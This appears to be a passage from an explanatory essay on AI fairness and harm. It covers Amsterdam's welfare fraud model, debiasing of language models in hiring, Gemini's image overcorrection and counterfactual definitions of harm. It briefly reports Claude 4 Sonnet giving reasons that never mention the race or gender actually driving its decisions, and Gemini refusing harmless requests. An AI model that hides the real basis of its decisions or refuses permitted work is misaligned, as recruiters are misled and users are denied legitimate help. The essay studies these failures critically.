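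Supporters of equal error rates have two replies. One is that institutions owe each group equal error rates, whether or not this improves anybody's results. A government that sends investigators to innocent people may owe every group the same protection against them. But that is a reason to protect group A better, and it is hard to see how harassing group B at random shows group A more respect. The other reply, from Hardt and colleagues, is that equal error rates give organisations a reason to gather better data. This is more persuasive, but it works only if the extra errors harm the decision-maker. A lender loses money when it misjudges borrowers, whereas a false fraud flag mostly harms the person investigated.

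### Equally accurate models that discriminate less

Sometimes a developer can reduce a disparity without losing accuracy, because many models fit the same data about equally well. Suppose a lender tests two models on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 500 in each group would repay.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers refused, group A | 50 (10%) | 150 (30%) |
| Good borrowers refused, group B | 250 (50%) | 150 (30%) |
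| Bad borrowers accepted, both groups | 100 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

A lender that looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer either model and could easily choose the first. The computer scientist Emily Black and colleagues argue that companies should have to search for less discriminatory alternatives before they use a model. The philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone defend a related standard. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the developer could improve its accuracy for that group without unreasonably compromising predictions for others.

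Experiments by Agarwal and colleagues suggest that fairer models with similar accuracy are often available, since the models they compared differed much more in fairness than in accuracy. The small models that score loans or benefit applications also take little computing power to train, so a company can try hundreds of variations.

The more accurate a model is, the less room there is to find a fairer one that is equally accurate. A perfect model leaves no room, because any change to its decisions would be a mistake. Chance can make a model look fairer than it is. If 20 models have the same true disparity and the test measures each one independently with a standard error of two percentage points, the model that scores best will on average appear nearly four points fairer than it is. The developer therefore has to check the chosen model on new data.

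Some people can still lose when a lender switches to an equally accurate model. Model 2 refuses 100 good borrowers in group A whom Model 1 would have accepted, although either model would refuse some borrowers, and Model 1 concentrated the refusals on one group. A company that searches for a better model and finds none can't prove that none exists, so a regulator has to decide how much searching is enough. American discrimination law already takes less discriminatory alternatives into account, as a later section explains.

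### Amsterdam's attempt to remove bias

Amsterdam has documented its attempt to remove bias from Smart Check, the welfare model described at the start, more fully than most organisations have documented theirs. The city gave several versions of the model to Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and ran the journalists' tests on its own records. Their joint account appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

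City staff began designing the model in 2019. More than half of the investigations of welfare applications were finding no wrongdoing, and the city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. The developers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, trained it on 3,400 past investigations, and left out nationality, gender, age and obvious proxies such as postcodes.

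The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city chose to measure bias by the share of each whole group that was wrongly flagged. By that measure, people without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, according to Lighthouse Reports. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The model also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

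Unusually, the city ran the same test on its caseworkers. They had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The developers responded by reweighing past cases. Among those that had warranted investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among those that had not, they did the reverse. The gap in false flags between the two nationality groups almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city reported in the Algorithm Register that it treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

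The correction also widened the gap in how often flags were wrong, to the disadvantage of Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports describes this kind of trade-off as mathematically guaranteed, which is too strong. The trade-off occurs when a developer moves flags from one group to another, but better information about applicants could narrow both gaps. After the reweighing, full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared even worse by comparison. The city told the journalists that its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

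Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials in a letter that reweighing might help people with a migration background overall while the model still discriminated against women among them, or against migrant women in particular postcodes. Reweighing does not prevent this, because its weights depend only on the traits the developer chooses.

In the 2023 live pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the reweighted model, and its flags now had consequences. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged too many people and hardly improved the detection of faulty applications.

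Nobody has established why the bias reversed. A threshold that was too low would explain the surplus of flags but not which groups received them. The people who applied in 2023 may have differed from those in the training data, which came only from past investigations. Chance may also have contributed. If half of the applicants were women, a 22% difference between the sexes in a pilot of this size would be statistically significant if the model wrongly flagged 30% of everyone, but not if it wrongly flagged about 15%, roughly the rate in the first test. The accounts disagree about whether a caseworker reviewed each application in parallel. Lighthouse Reports says that the model had fully replaced that step, so the city could not compare the model with caseworkers on the same cases.

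Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. He and others wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 and later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot with so much bias. The city estimates it spent €500,000 on development and €35,000 on advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

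Stopping was reasonable, since the model had failed at both of its purposes and further tests would have exposed real applicants to needless investigations. But it did not end the bias, because the work went back to caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that this was "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct. The Participation Council answered that it had always considered the old process discriminatory too, and its members would have preferred the city to deal with the rising cost of living and its own distrust of people on benefits. Amsterdam has promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but has postponed publication several times.

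## Reducing bias in language models

A language model often has no score or threshold to adjust, and it handles thousands of tasks, so most methods designed for scoring tools do not directly apply. A developer can select the training text or change the post-training. An employer that pays for access to a finished model can usually change only the instructions it gives the model and the information it supplies about each applicant. Anyone who can run the model on their own computers can also edit how it represents race or gender while it runs.

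### Training text and post-training

Selecting the training text changes which associations a model learns, but the method is imprecise. In the experiment described earlier, leaving out text from Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral but had mixed effects on race scores. Testing each selection also requires training a new model, which is expensive when the model is large.

Post-training changes how the model uses what it has learned. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model on many examples of how the Model Spec, the company's public account of how its models should behave, applies to real situations. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes using "political even-handedness" to guide both Claude's training and its evaluation for bias, with the aim that Claude treat opposing political views with equal depth and quality of analysis.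 This aim differs from treating protected groups equally, because a model could present both sides of a tax debate fairly and still rate speakers of African American English as less hireable.

Post-training can change how models treat different groups, but developers do not control the result precisely. In hiring audits, gaps between groups have reversed from one model generation to the next, and in one study post-training increased the penalty for older applicants.

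### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest method is to tell the model not to discriminate. The instruction may influence the model's answer, but it doesn't change the model itself. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested such instructions on Claude 2.0, which is now several generations old. They used 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or offer someone a job, and varied the person's age, race and gender to produce 9,450 questions. A "yes" always favoured the person.

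Their discrimination score compares the log-odds of a "yes" for a group with the log-odds for a 60-year-old white man:

score = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] − ln[*p*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)],

where *p* is the probability of a "yes" for the group and *p*<sub>0</sub> is the probability for the white man. If *p*<sub>0</sub> is 50%, a score of 1 means that *p* is 73%. Without any special instructions, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and it disfavoured people over 60. The gaps by race were smaller when names rather than explicit labels signalled the group.

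Two instructions worked particularly well. One told the model that discrimination was illegal, and the other asked it to imagine the same profile with every protected characteristic removed. Each reduced the average score to about 0.15, a score that would raise a 50% chance of a "yes" to 54%. The new decisions correlated with the original ones at about 0.92, so the model had not started giving everyone the same answer. But the questions had no correct answers, so the test could not show whether the decisions had become better or worse.

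These results did not hold in more realistic conditions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real CVs and four different anti-bias instructions, including one from Tamkin and colleagues. With a simple prompt, the gaps almost disappeared. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. Averaged over the four instructions, the gap in interview rates for the open model Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction.

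Small changes to the task had effects an employer could hardly have predicted. The gap disappeared when the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering, but it came back when the prompt also required them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing the mentions of diversity from Meta's description of its culture made little difference to the preference for Black and female candidates.

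The models' explanations did not reveal the problem either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. The model's reasoning never mentioned either trait. A recruiter reading these explanations would have found only ordinary reasons for each decision.

Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, also found prompts unreliable for reducing bias. Their work comes from a 2024 thesis and covers older models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They combined 120 CVs with different names or pronouns and asked each model how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and how much to pay. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire women than men with the same CV, but most recommended lower pay for women. Neither asking for reasons nor adding a statement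 about diversity, equity and inclusion consistently reduced these differences. Asking for reasons also had a large side effect, making models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

Gerszberg and colleagues measured bias in a way that makes it hard to tell how badly the prompts failed. Their score is one minus the p-value, where the p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. With 3,000 answers per gender, the score is almost exactly 1 whether the hiring rates are 50% and 60% or 50% and 55%, so a prompt that halved the gap could appear to have no effect.

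Karvonen and Marks provide better evidence, because they report the gaps themselves. But they tested models from 2024 and 2025, and the newer models in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit showed no significant gaps. An employer should therefore test the exact prompt it intends to use, and test it again after changing the wording or the model.

### Hiding names and other cues

An employer can also delete names and pronouns from a CV before giving it to the model. But other details can act as proxies, as they can with scoring tools.

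Karvonen and Marks took anonymised CVs and added one line saying that the candidate was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. Two of the colleges, Howard and Morehouse, are historically Black, and the other two, Georgetown and Emory, are mostly white. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges even though the prompts warned against bias. The researchers reduced this gap by editing the models' internal representation of race, which suggests that race was at least part of the reason for it, although differences in the colleges' prestige may also have contributed.

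The employer could also delete colleges, but that would remove information that may be relevant to the job. Software could hide dialect by rewriting each answer in standard English, but the employer would then learn less about how well the applicant writes.

The employer also supplies the job advertisement, which it can change more easily than a CV. When Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested six small models, advertisements with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered female candidates' scores, while words such as "collaborative" partly reversed the effect. The job titles changed along with the wording, for example from sales strategist to patient care coordinator, so the words may not explain the whole difference. The researchers recommend checking the vocabulary of an advertisement before publishing it. This might also help attract non-White applicants, since models playing non-White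 job-seekers showed less interest in jobs whose advertisements emphasised cultural fit.

### Editing the model's representation of race and gender

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at every layer. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a direction in these numbers. For example, moving the activations one way along a direction makes the model treat the text as more "male", and moving them the other way makes it treat the text as more "female".

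Karvonen and Marks used this to make the model's activations neutral with respect to race and gender. Their method has four steps, which they carried out at every layer:

1. Give the model texts about people from two groups, such as Black and White candidates, and calculate the average activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, adjust for how much each number normally varies, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives the direction *u*.
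3. Measure how far each group's average lies along *u*, and take the midpoint, *b*.
4. When the model reads a new CV, move its activations *v* to the midpoint along that direction.

For a single trait, the last step is

*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*,

where ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the position of *v* along the direction. Suppose the average position is 4 for White candidates and 2 for Black candidates, so that *b* is 3. The edit moves a CV at 3.6 down to 3 and a CV at 2.2 up to 3. The two CVs no longer differ along that direction, but everything at right angles to it stays the same.

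The researchers found the directions using short invented texts and then applied them to real CVs. In four open models, the edit kept the gaps below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked on the college test, although the texts used to find the direction had not signalled race through colleges. An earlier attempt by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan, which Karvonen and Marks cite, reduced racial bias by only about half and worked poorly when the prompt changed.

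The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. A cruder version that set the position to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. In settings where a model had shown no bias, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points.

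Editing a model's activations seems the most reliable method an employer could use to reduce bias in hiring, but only one study supports this. The study compared only Black with White candidates and male with female candidates, and most of its prompts did not include a detailed job description. Employers that use a commercial model over the internet cannot normally edit its activations, so they would depend on the developer to do it.

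### Overcorrection

In tests by Tamkin and colleagues and by Karvonen and Marks, most gaps by race and gender favoured groups that have historically faced discrimination. Tamkin and colleagues speculate that the people who rated answers during post-training may have had different preferences from the average American voter, or that the model may have overgeneralised from examples meant to counteract racism and sexism. They leave open whether an organisation should correct such gaps, because that depends on its view of affirmative action.

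The best-known case of overcorrection began in February 2024, when Google added a feature to its Gemini chatbot that generated images of people. According to MobileSyrup (2024), users who asked for Nazi-era German soldiers received pictures of racially diverse people, and Gemini also added non-white people to pictures of the US Founding Fathers. The images spread widely online, and Google stopped the feature from generating people about three weeks after launch, as Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported.

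In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, the Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) gave two causes for the errors. First, Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because a user anywhere in the world might ask for football players or someone walking a dog, but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Second, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests entirely.

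Google's original aim was reasonable. A request for "a football player" does not specify ethnicity, and a model that always drew the same kind of person would reproduce any imbalance in its training images. But Google applied a rule suited to such requests even when the request did imply ethnicity, as with a soldier in a particular army at a particular time.

### When a difference between groups matters

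Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that the Gemini images were a symptom of a wider problem. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. A model could score perfectly on those 32 by ignoring group membership.

A language model should ignore race when two accountants with the same experience and references apply for the same job, because race has no bearing on the work. But it should take religion into account in one of the legal questions that Wang and colleagues wrote, about a clothing store that forbids its employees to wear anything on their heads. American law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice, so the store may refuse to let someone wear a baseball cap but can't refuse a hijab on the same grounds. A model that treats the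 two alike gets the law wrong, and its mistake would hurt Muslim women in particular.

The researchers wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. In half of each set, the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. They calculated two scores:

- Difference awareness is the share of questions with a relevant difference on which the model picks the correct group.
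- Contextual awareness is the number of those correct picks, divided by the same number plus the times the model distinguishes between groups when it should not.

Suppose a model picks the correct group in 600 of the 1,000 questions with a relevant difference, and wrongly distinguishes between groups in 200 of the other 1,000. Its difference awareness is 0.6 and its contextual awareness is 600/800, or 0.75. The contextual awareness score is needed because a model that always distinguished between groups could do well on difference awareness.

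GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two older fairness benchmarks but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new measures. Across ten models, those with more general knowledge had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. When the researchers added four anti-bias instructions, one from Tamkin and colleagues, to the prompts of three larger models, difference awareness fell in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was.

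This experiment tested instructions, so it does not show that post-training has the same effect. It also did not cover medicine, although Wang and colleagues cite research in which medical models that ignored group differences were worse at correcting racial disparities. Acting on irrelevant group differences is also dangerous in medicine. Omar and colleagues found that social labels changed the care that models recommended for otherwise identical patients.

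Half of the question sets concern values, and their answers can be disputed. An example is whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans into an occupation in which they are underrepresented. A model's "no" may reflect a common political view rather than a failure to recognize a difference between groups. Wang and colleagues accept that users may hold other values and advise against averaging the sets. Answers to the questions about law and facts are better evidence of a defect, although the instructions affected those answers less.

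Wang and colleagues found that telling a model to notice differences could raise its difference awareness but lowered its contextual awareness. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided the task into two steps. The model first decides whether group membership should matter in the situation, and then answers the question. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on the four sets of questions about values. The two-step method achieved the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set. In all but two combinations, it also beat the ordinary prompt, a request to reconsider and a prompt that defined the two principles.

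Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can often recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because that rule is easier to apply. Switching off the internal units most associated with difference awareness reduced that awareness by 17% on average, far more than switching off random units did, which suggests that the models contain something that supports it. Supplying the correct answer to the method's first step did not always improve the final decision, so the method is not a complete remedy. It also carries over the disputed answers to the questions about values.

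The two-step method could help an employer decide when to use internal editing. Race should make no difference in screening CVs for an accounting job, so removing the model's information about it is appropriate. The same edit could be harmful in a chatbot that advises staff about religious accommodation or discrimination law. Karvonen and Marks checked for damage with MMLU, a test that was not designed to detect that problem.

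### What system cards report

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it and what they found. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists one bias test, on "first-person fairness", which means treating a chatbot's users fairly whatever their demographic group. This matters to the many people who ask a chatbot for advice, but it does not cover people whom a user asks about, such as job applicants. The later card for GPT-6 Astra opens with seven points about the safety of the launch, none of which concerns bias between groups.

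A recent Anthropic system card lists three tests under bias and integrity: political even-handedness, the BBQ question benchmark and election integrity. Only BBQ directly concerns stereotypes about protected groups, and, as explained earlier, it is now too easy to reveal much about current models.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's list of bias tests includes hiring or lending decisions, dialect, or difference awareness. In their cards, both companies give more attention to excessive caution, the other fault in Gemini. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests, and Anthropic's card has a section on how its model handles such requests.

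A developer could reply that it cannot test every use of a general-purpose model, or that its rules forbid some uses. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in 2023 that they did not permit automated decisions in the high-risk uses they studied. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) accepts that developers cannot foresee every use, so it does not require particular outcomes, such as selection rates that satisfy the four-fifths rule. It asks developers to disclose information about a system's context and supply chain, and to evaluate the system under different design decisions and inputs. For hiring, a developer could publish how the gaps between groups change when a company description, a limit on how many candidates to accept, or an anti-bias instruction is added. An employer could then see which of these changes affected the model before using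 it on real applicants.

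## What counts as harm, and when harm is undue

The methods in the last two sections compare how a system treats different people. Judging harm involves comparing what happened to a person with what would otherwise have happened to them. Under the most widely accepted definition, the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

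Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula that an AI system could use. They imagine a disease that kills half of the people who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom then die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%, half of whom would have recovered on their own. Per 100 patients, the results are:

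| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Survive either way | 50 | 40 |
| Die either way | 20 | 10 |
| Total survivors | 80 | 80 |

A system that compares only survival rates would rank the two treatments equally. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour Treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

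Their formula compares the action taken, *a*, with a default action, *ā*, such as giving no treatment. For a person in circumstances *x* with outcome *y*, the harm is

*h* = Σ<sub>*y*\*</sub> P(*Y*<sub>*ā*</sub> = *y*\* | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max{0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y*\*) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)}.

*U* measures how good an outcome is for the person, and *y*\* stands for each outcome the default might have produced. The probability takes into account what actually happened to the person. The "max" counts only outcomes better than the actual one, so a benefit in one case cannot cancel a harm in another.

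Suppose survival is worth 1 and death 0. A patient who dies after Treatment 2 had a 50% chance of surviving without it, so the harm is 0.5. Since 20% of patients die after Treatment 2, its average harm is 0.1. The average harm of Treatment 1 is zero, because everyone who dies after it would have died without it. A matching formula for benefit gives 0.3 for Treatment 1 and 0.4 for Treatment 2. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, which equals the increase in the survival rate over no treatment.

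To make a system avoid harm, Richens and colleagues replace *U* with a harm-penalised utility:

*V* = *U* − *λh*.

The number *λ* sets how averse the system is to causing harm. If *λ* is 0, the two treatments tie at 0.8. If *λ* is 1, Treatment 1 still scores 0.8 but Treatment 2 scores 0.7. In general, the system accepts an extra unit of harm only if it brings at least 1 + *λ* extra units of benefit. With *λ* = 1, a treatment that kills one more patient who would have lived has to save at least two more who would have died. Choosing *λ* is a moral decision that data cannot settle.

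Richens and colleagues also applied the formula to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, based on clinical trial data. Setting *λ* to 100 lowered the recommended dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. In the model, a lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90% while reducing average improvement in symptoms by only 2%.

Aversion to harm differs from aversion to risk. In another example, an AI assistant manages an investment for Alice. It can enlarge, shrink or cancel the investment, or make a trade that adds $10 to her return for certain. An assistant that penalises risk never chooses the trade, because it accepts a lower expected return for Alice to avoid ordinary market losses, and it may even cancel the investment. If the assistant penalises harm instead, it counts only the losses that its own action would add, so it never lowers her expected return.

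The main practical difficulty is that nobody can observe both what happened to a patient and what would have happened otherwise. A clinical trial of either treatment would show 80% survival with treatment and 50% without. From those figures alone, the share of all patients whom the treatment killed but who would have lived without it could be anything from 0% to 20%. Distinguishing the treatments requires knowing how each one works. Researchers still use the definition. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies it to an AI system's own estimate of the harm its decisions cause, and suggests that outsiders can approximately infer that estimate from data.

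### Choosing the default

The formula does not specify the default action, and whether an action counts as harm can depend on which default is used. Suppose Alice considers giving Bob golf clubs but decides to keep them. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, but most people would say Alice failed to benefit him, not that she harmed him. Richens and colleagues agree, and set the default to "no clubs". If Alice were a shop clerk and Bob had already paid, the default would be to hand over the clubs, and keeping them would harm him. By the same reasoning, a doctor whose guidelines require treatment harms a dying patient by withholding it, while a passing stranger who does not treat the patient only fails to help.

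The default matters just as much for a lender's model. If the default is "no loan", a refusal can never harm the applicant, however biased it is, but a biased refusal can be a serious harm if the default is the decision an unbiased lender would have made. Somebody therefore has to decide what applicants are entitled to before calculating the harm.

Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern object that if "no treatment" is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. This is true, but Richens and colleagues do not recommend minimising harm alone. In their example, treating nobody scores 0.5 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1*λ*, so Treatment 2 is better when *λ* is below 3. The objection is stronger against a system with a very large *λ*, which would rarely do anything risky.

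### Harm that would have happened anyway

Suppose a hiring tool rejects a qualified woman because of her sex, but without the tool, a manager would have rejected her for the same reason. The simple counterfactual account implies that the tool did not harm her, because she would not have got the job either way. This seems wrong. Philosophers call this the problem of preemption.

Richens and colleagues deal with it by measuring only the tool's direct effect. They would hold fixed the fact that the manager did not reject her and change only the tool's decision. She would then have got the job, so the tool harmed her. But direct effects are not always the right measure. A thief who takes $1 from someone, and thereby stops another thief from taking $2, has harmed the victim, but someone who shoots a captive to spare them death by torture arguably has not harmed the captive. The two cases have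 the same causal structure, yet Richens and colleagues use the direct effect for the thief and the total effect for the shooter. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) complain that this freedom to choose the measure lets people tailor the result.

Their own definition uses a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

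- The person ends up below the default level.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

They test for causation by changing the action while keeping some of the other facts as they actually were, which solves the hiring tool problem in a similar way. The default level can depend on custom. A customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters can expect one, but not in a country without that custom.

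In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car finds a stationary vehicle ahead and steers into a safety fence, injuring the driver, Bob. If the car had done nothing, it would have hit the vehicle and injured him more severely. Taking "uninjured" as the default, they conclude that the car harmed Bob, but the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified because the alternative was worse. Bob replies that he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. The definition helps Bob and the manufacturer see that they disagree about which alternatives were available.

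The two definitions give different figures for the original treatments. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern calculate that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%, compared with 0% and 10% for Richens and colleagues. Treatment 1 fails to save 20% of patients, four-fifths of whom would have survived with Treatment 2. Treatment 2 directly causes all the deaths among patients who receive it, including those whom the disease would have killed.

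Richens and colleagues reply with a counterexample. An officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper would have fired if the officer had tried, and another shoots the soldier because the officer does not. The soldier would have died either way. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sniper did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so Beckers and colleagues' definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier. Both approaches handle most of the standard examples, but only after someone makes a moral judgement about the default, the alternatives or the relevant causes.

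### Three treatments and a circular ranking

In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) raise a different objection, which applies when there are more than two options. Their example has three hypothetical ways to manage latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease. The table lists the outcomes from worst to best.

| Outcome | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
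|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Death within a year | 1/6 | – | – |
| 2. Tuberculosis resistant to strong antibiotics | – | 1/2 | – |
| 3. Tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics | – | – | 5/6 |
| 4. Latent tuberculosis | 5/6 | – | – |
| 5. Cure with side effects | – | 1/2 | – |
| 6. Cure without side effects | – | – | 1/6 |

Suppose a hospital switches to a new treatment whenever it would help at least as many patients as it would harm. If a patient's outcome under one treatment is independent of their outcome under another, the comparisons are:

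- Strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for 58% of patients.
- Weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for 58%.
- No treatment is better than weak antibiotics for 69%.

A hospital that followed the rule would switch to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, leaving most of its patients worse off than if it had never treated them. The circle does not require the outcomes to be independent. However they are related, the first two figures lie between 50% and 67%, and the third between 67% and 83%.

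The rule ranks treatments in a circle because it counts how many patients do better or worse but not by how much, so avoiding death counts the same as avoiding side effects. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to give each outcome a utility and call a treatment harmful if its average utility is lower than that of the standard of care. A trial can measure this without anyone knowing what would have happened to each patient under the other treatment, and the resulting ranking cannot be circular.

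But the ranking depends heavily on the utilities. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first with an average of 6, followed by weak antibiotics with 5 and no treatment with 4.2. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order reverses, with no treatment averaging 6.7, weak antibiotics 5.8 and strong antibiotics 5. Sawant and Stensrud acknowledge that a suitable choice of utilities can produce any order.

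Their objection does not refute Richens and colleagues' formula, which accounts for the size of each harm. If the outcomes are independent and worth 1 to 6, and "no treatment" is always the default, strong antibiotics cause an average harm of 0.83 and weak ones 0.69. Each treatment then has a single score, so the ranking cannot be circular. The objection applies to rules that count only how many people are harmed and that change the default whenever a new treatment becomes standard, as medicine often does.

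Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) reach a similar but more general conclusion in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. They prove that preferences based on counterfactuals are consistent if people state them over everything that could have happened under every option. Pairwise choices can still form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, but comparing all options against the same full set prevents this. The drawback is that a choice between two treatments may depend on a third that is not available.

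A rule that penalises harm may also accept a worse average outcome. If Treatment 2 saved 85 patients in 100 instead of 80 but still killed ten who would have lived, a system with *λ* = 1 would choose Treatment 1, and five more people would die. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil use Russian roulette to illustrate the problem, since such a rule can favour a one-in-six chance of death over a one-in-seven chance. Koch and colleagues answer that the same preference looks reasonable in a bail hearing with the same probabilities. Suppose that 83% of defendants would avoid rearrest if released and 86% if the judge imposed cash bail, which may lead to detention. If the outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of defendants and causes one for 12%. A judge could reasonably give more weight to the harm the state causes and choose release.

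Expected utility avoids this drawback, but it treats a patient killed by a doctor the same as one killed by a disease. Beckers and colleagues object that it also seems to favour killing a healthy man and using his organs to save five patients. A supporter could assign a lower utility to deaths after Treatment 2. However, Richens and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, any fixed scoring of actions and outcomes will favour a needlessly harmful action in some changed environment, though the theorem does not show how likely such a change is. Researchers can measure expected utility, which is a great advantage when comparing treatments. But the survival rate alone would not justify Treatment 2 to the families of the ten patients who would have lived without it.

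### What makes harm undue

A person can be left worse off without being wronged, as when someone else gets a promotion they applied for, an example The Ethics Centre gives. The philosopher Joel Feinberg therefore defined harm, for the purposes of law, as a setback to someone's interests caused by another person's wrongful act or omission. Nature or bad luck can defeat an interest, he explained, but only people can "invade" one.

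This definition needs a separate account of what is wrongful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* adds that "interests" is also unclear, since philosophers disagree about whether interests consist of pleasure, satisfied desires or things that are good for people whether or not they want them. It is simpler to use "harm" for the setback and "undue harm" for a setback that is also wrongful. Several considerations help determine whether a setback is wrongful.

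Harm is most clearly undue when it is needless. Richens and colleagues call an action "strictly harmful" if some alternative has at least as high an expected utility and causes less harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful when Treatment 1 is available. A lender is in a similar position if it could switch to an equally accurate model that refuses fewer creditworthy applicants, although the comparison is harder if the new model would wrongly refuse different people.

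If every option involves some harm, the benefit has to be in proportion to it. Curing a disease justifies a surgeon's incision, but a trivial improvement in appearance that the patient never requested does not. The factor 1 + *λ* is one way to express the required proportion. Beckers and colleagues show how the default affects this judgement. In their example, a drug keeps a patient stable, while surgery cures most patients but kills a few. If the default is full health, surgery causes less expected harm than the drug as long as the risk of death is below 50%. If the patient has become used to the drug and regards stability as normal, the drug causes no harm but surgery does.

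Consent can make a harm permissible. A competent patient may accept the risk of a treatment, and a surgeon who respects a patient's refusal of a life-saving operation does not wrong them. But consent requires that people understand the risk and have a real opportunity to refuse it. Job applicants who do not know that an AI tool is screening them have not consented, and people who depend on welfare can hardly choose not to apply in order to avoid a fraud check.

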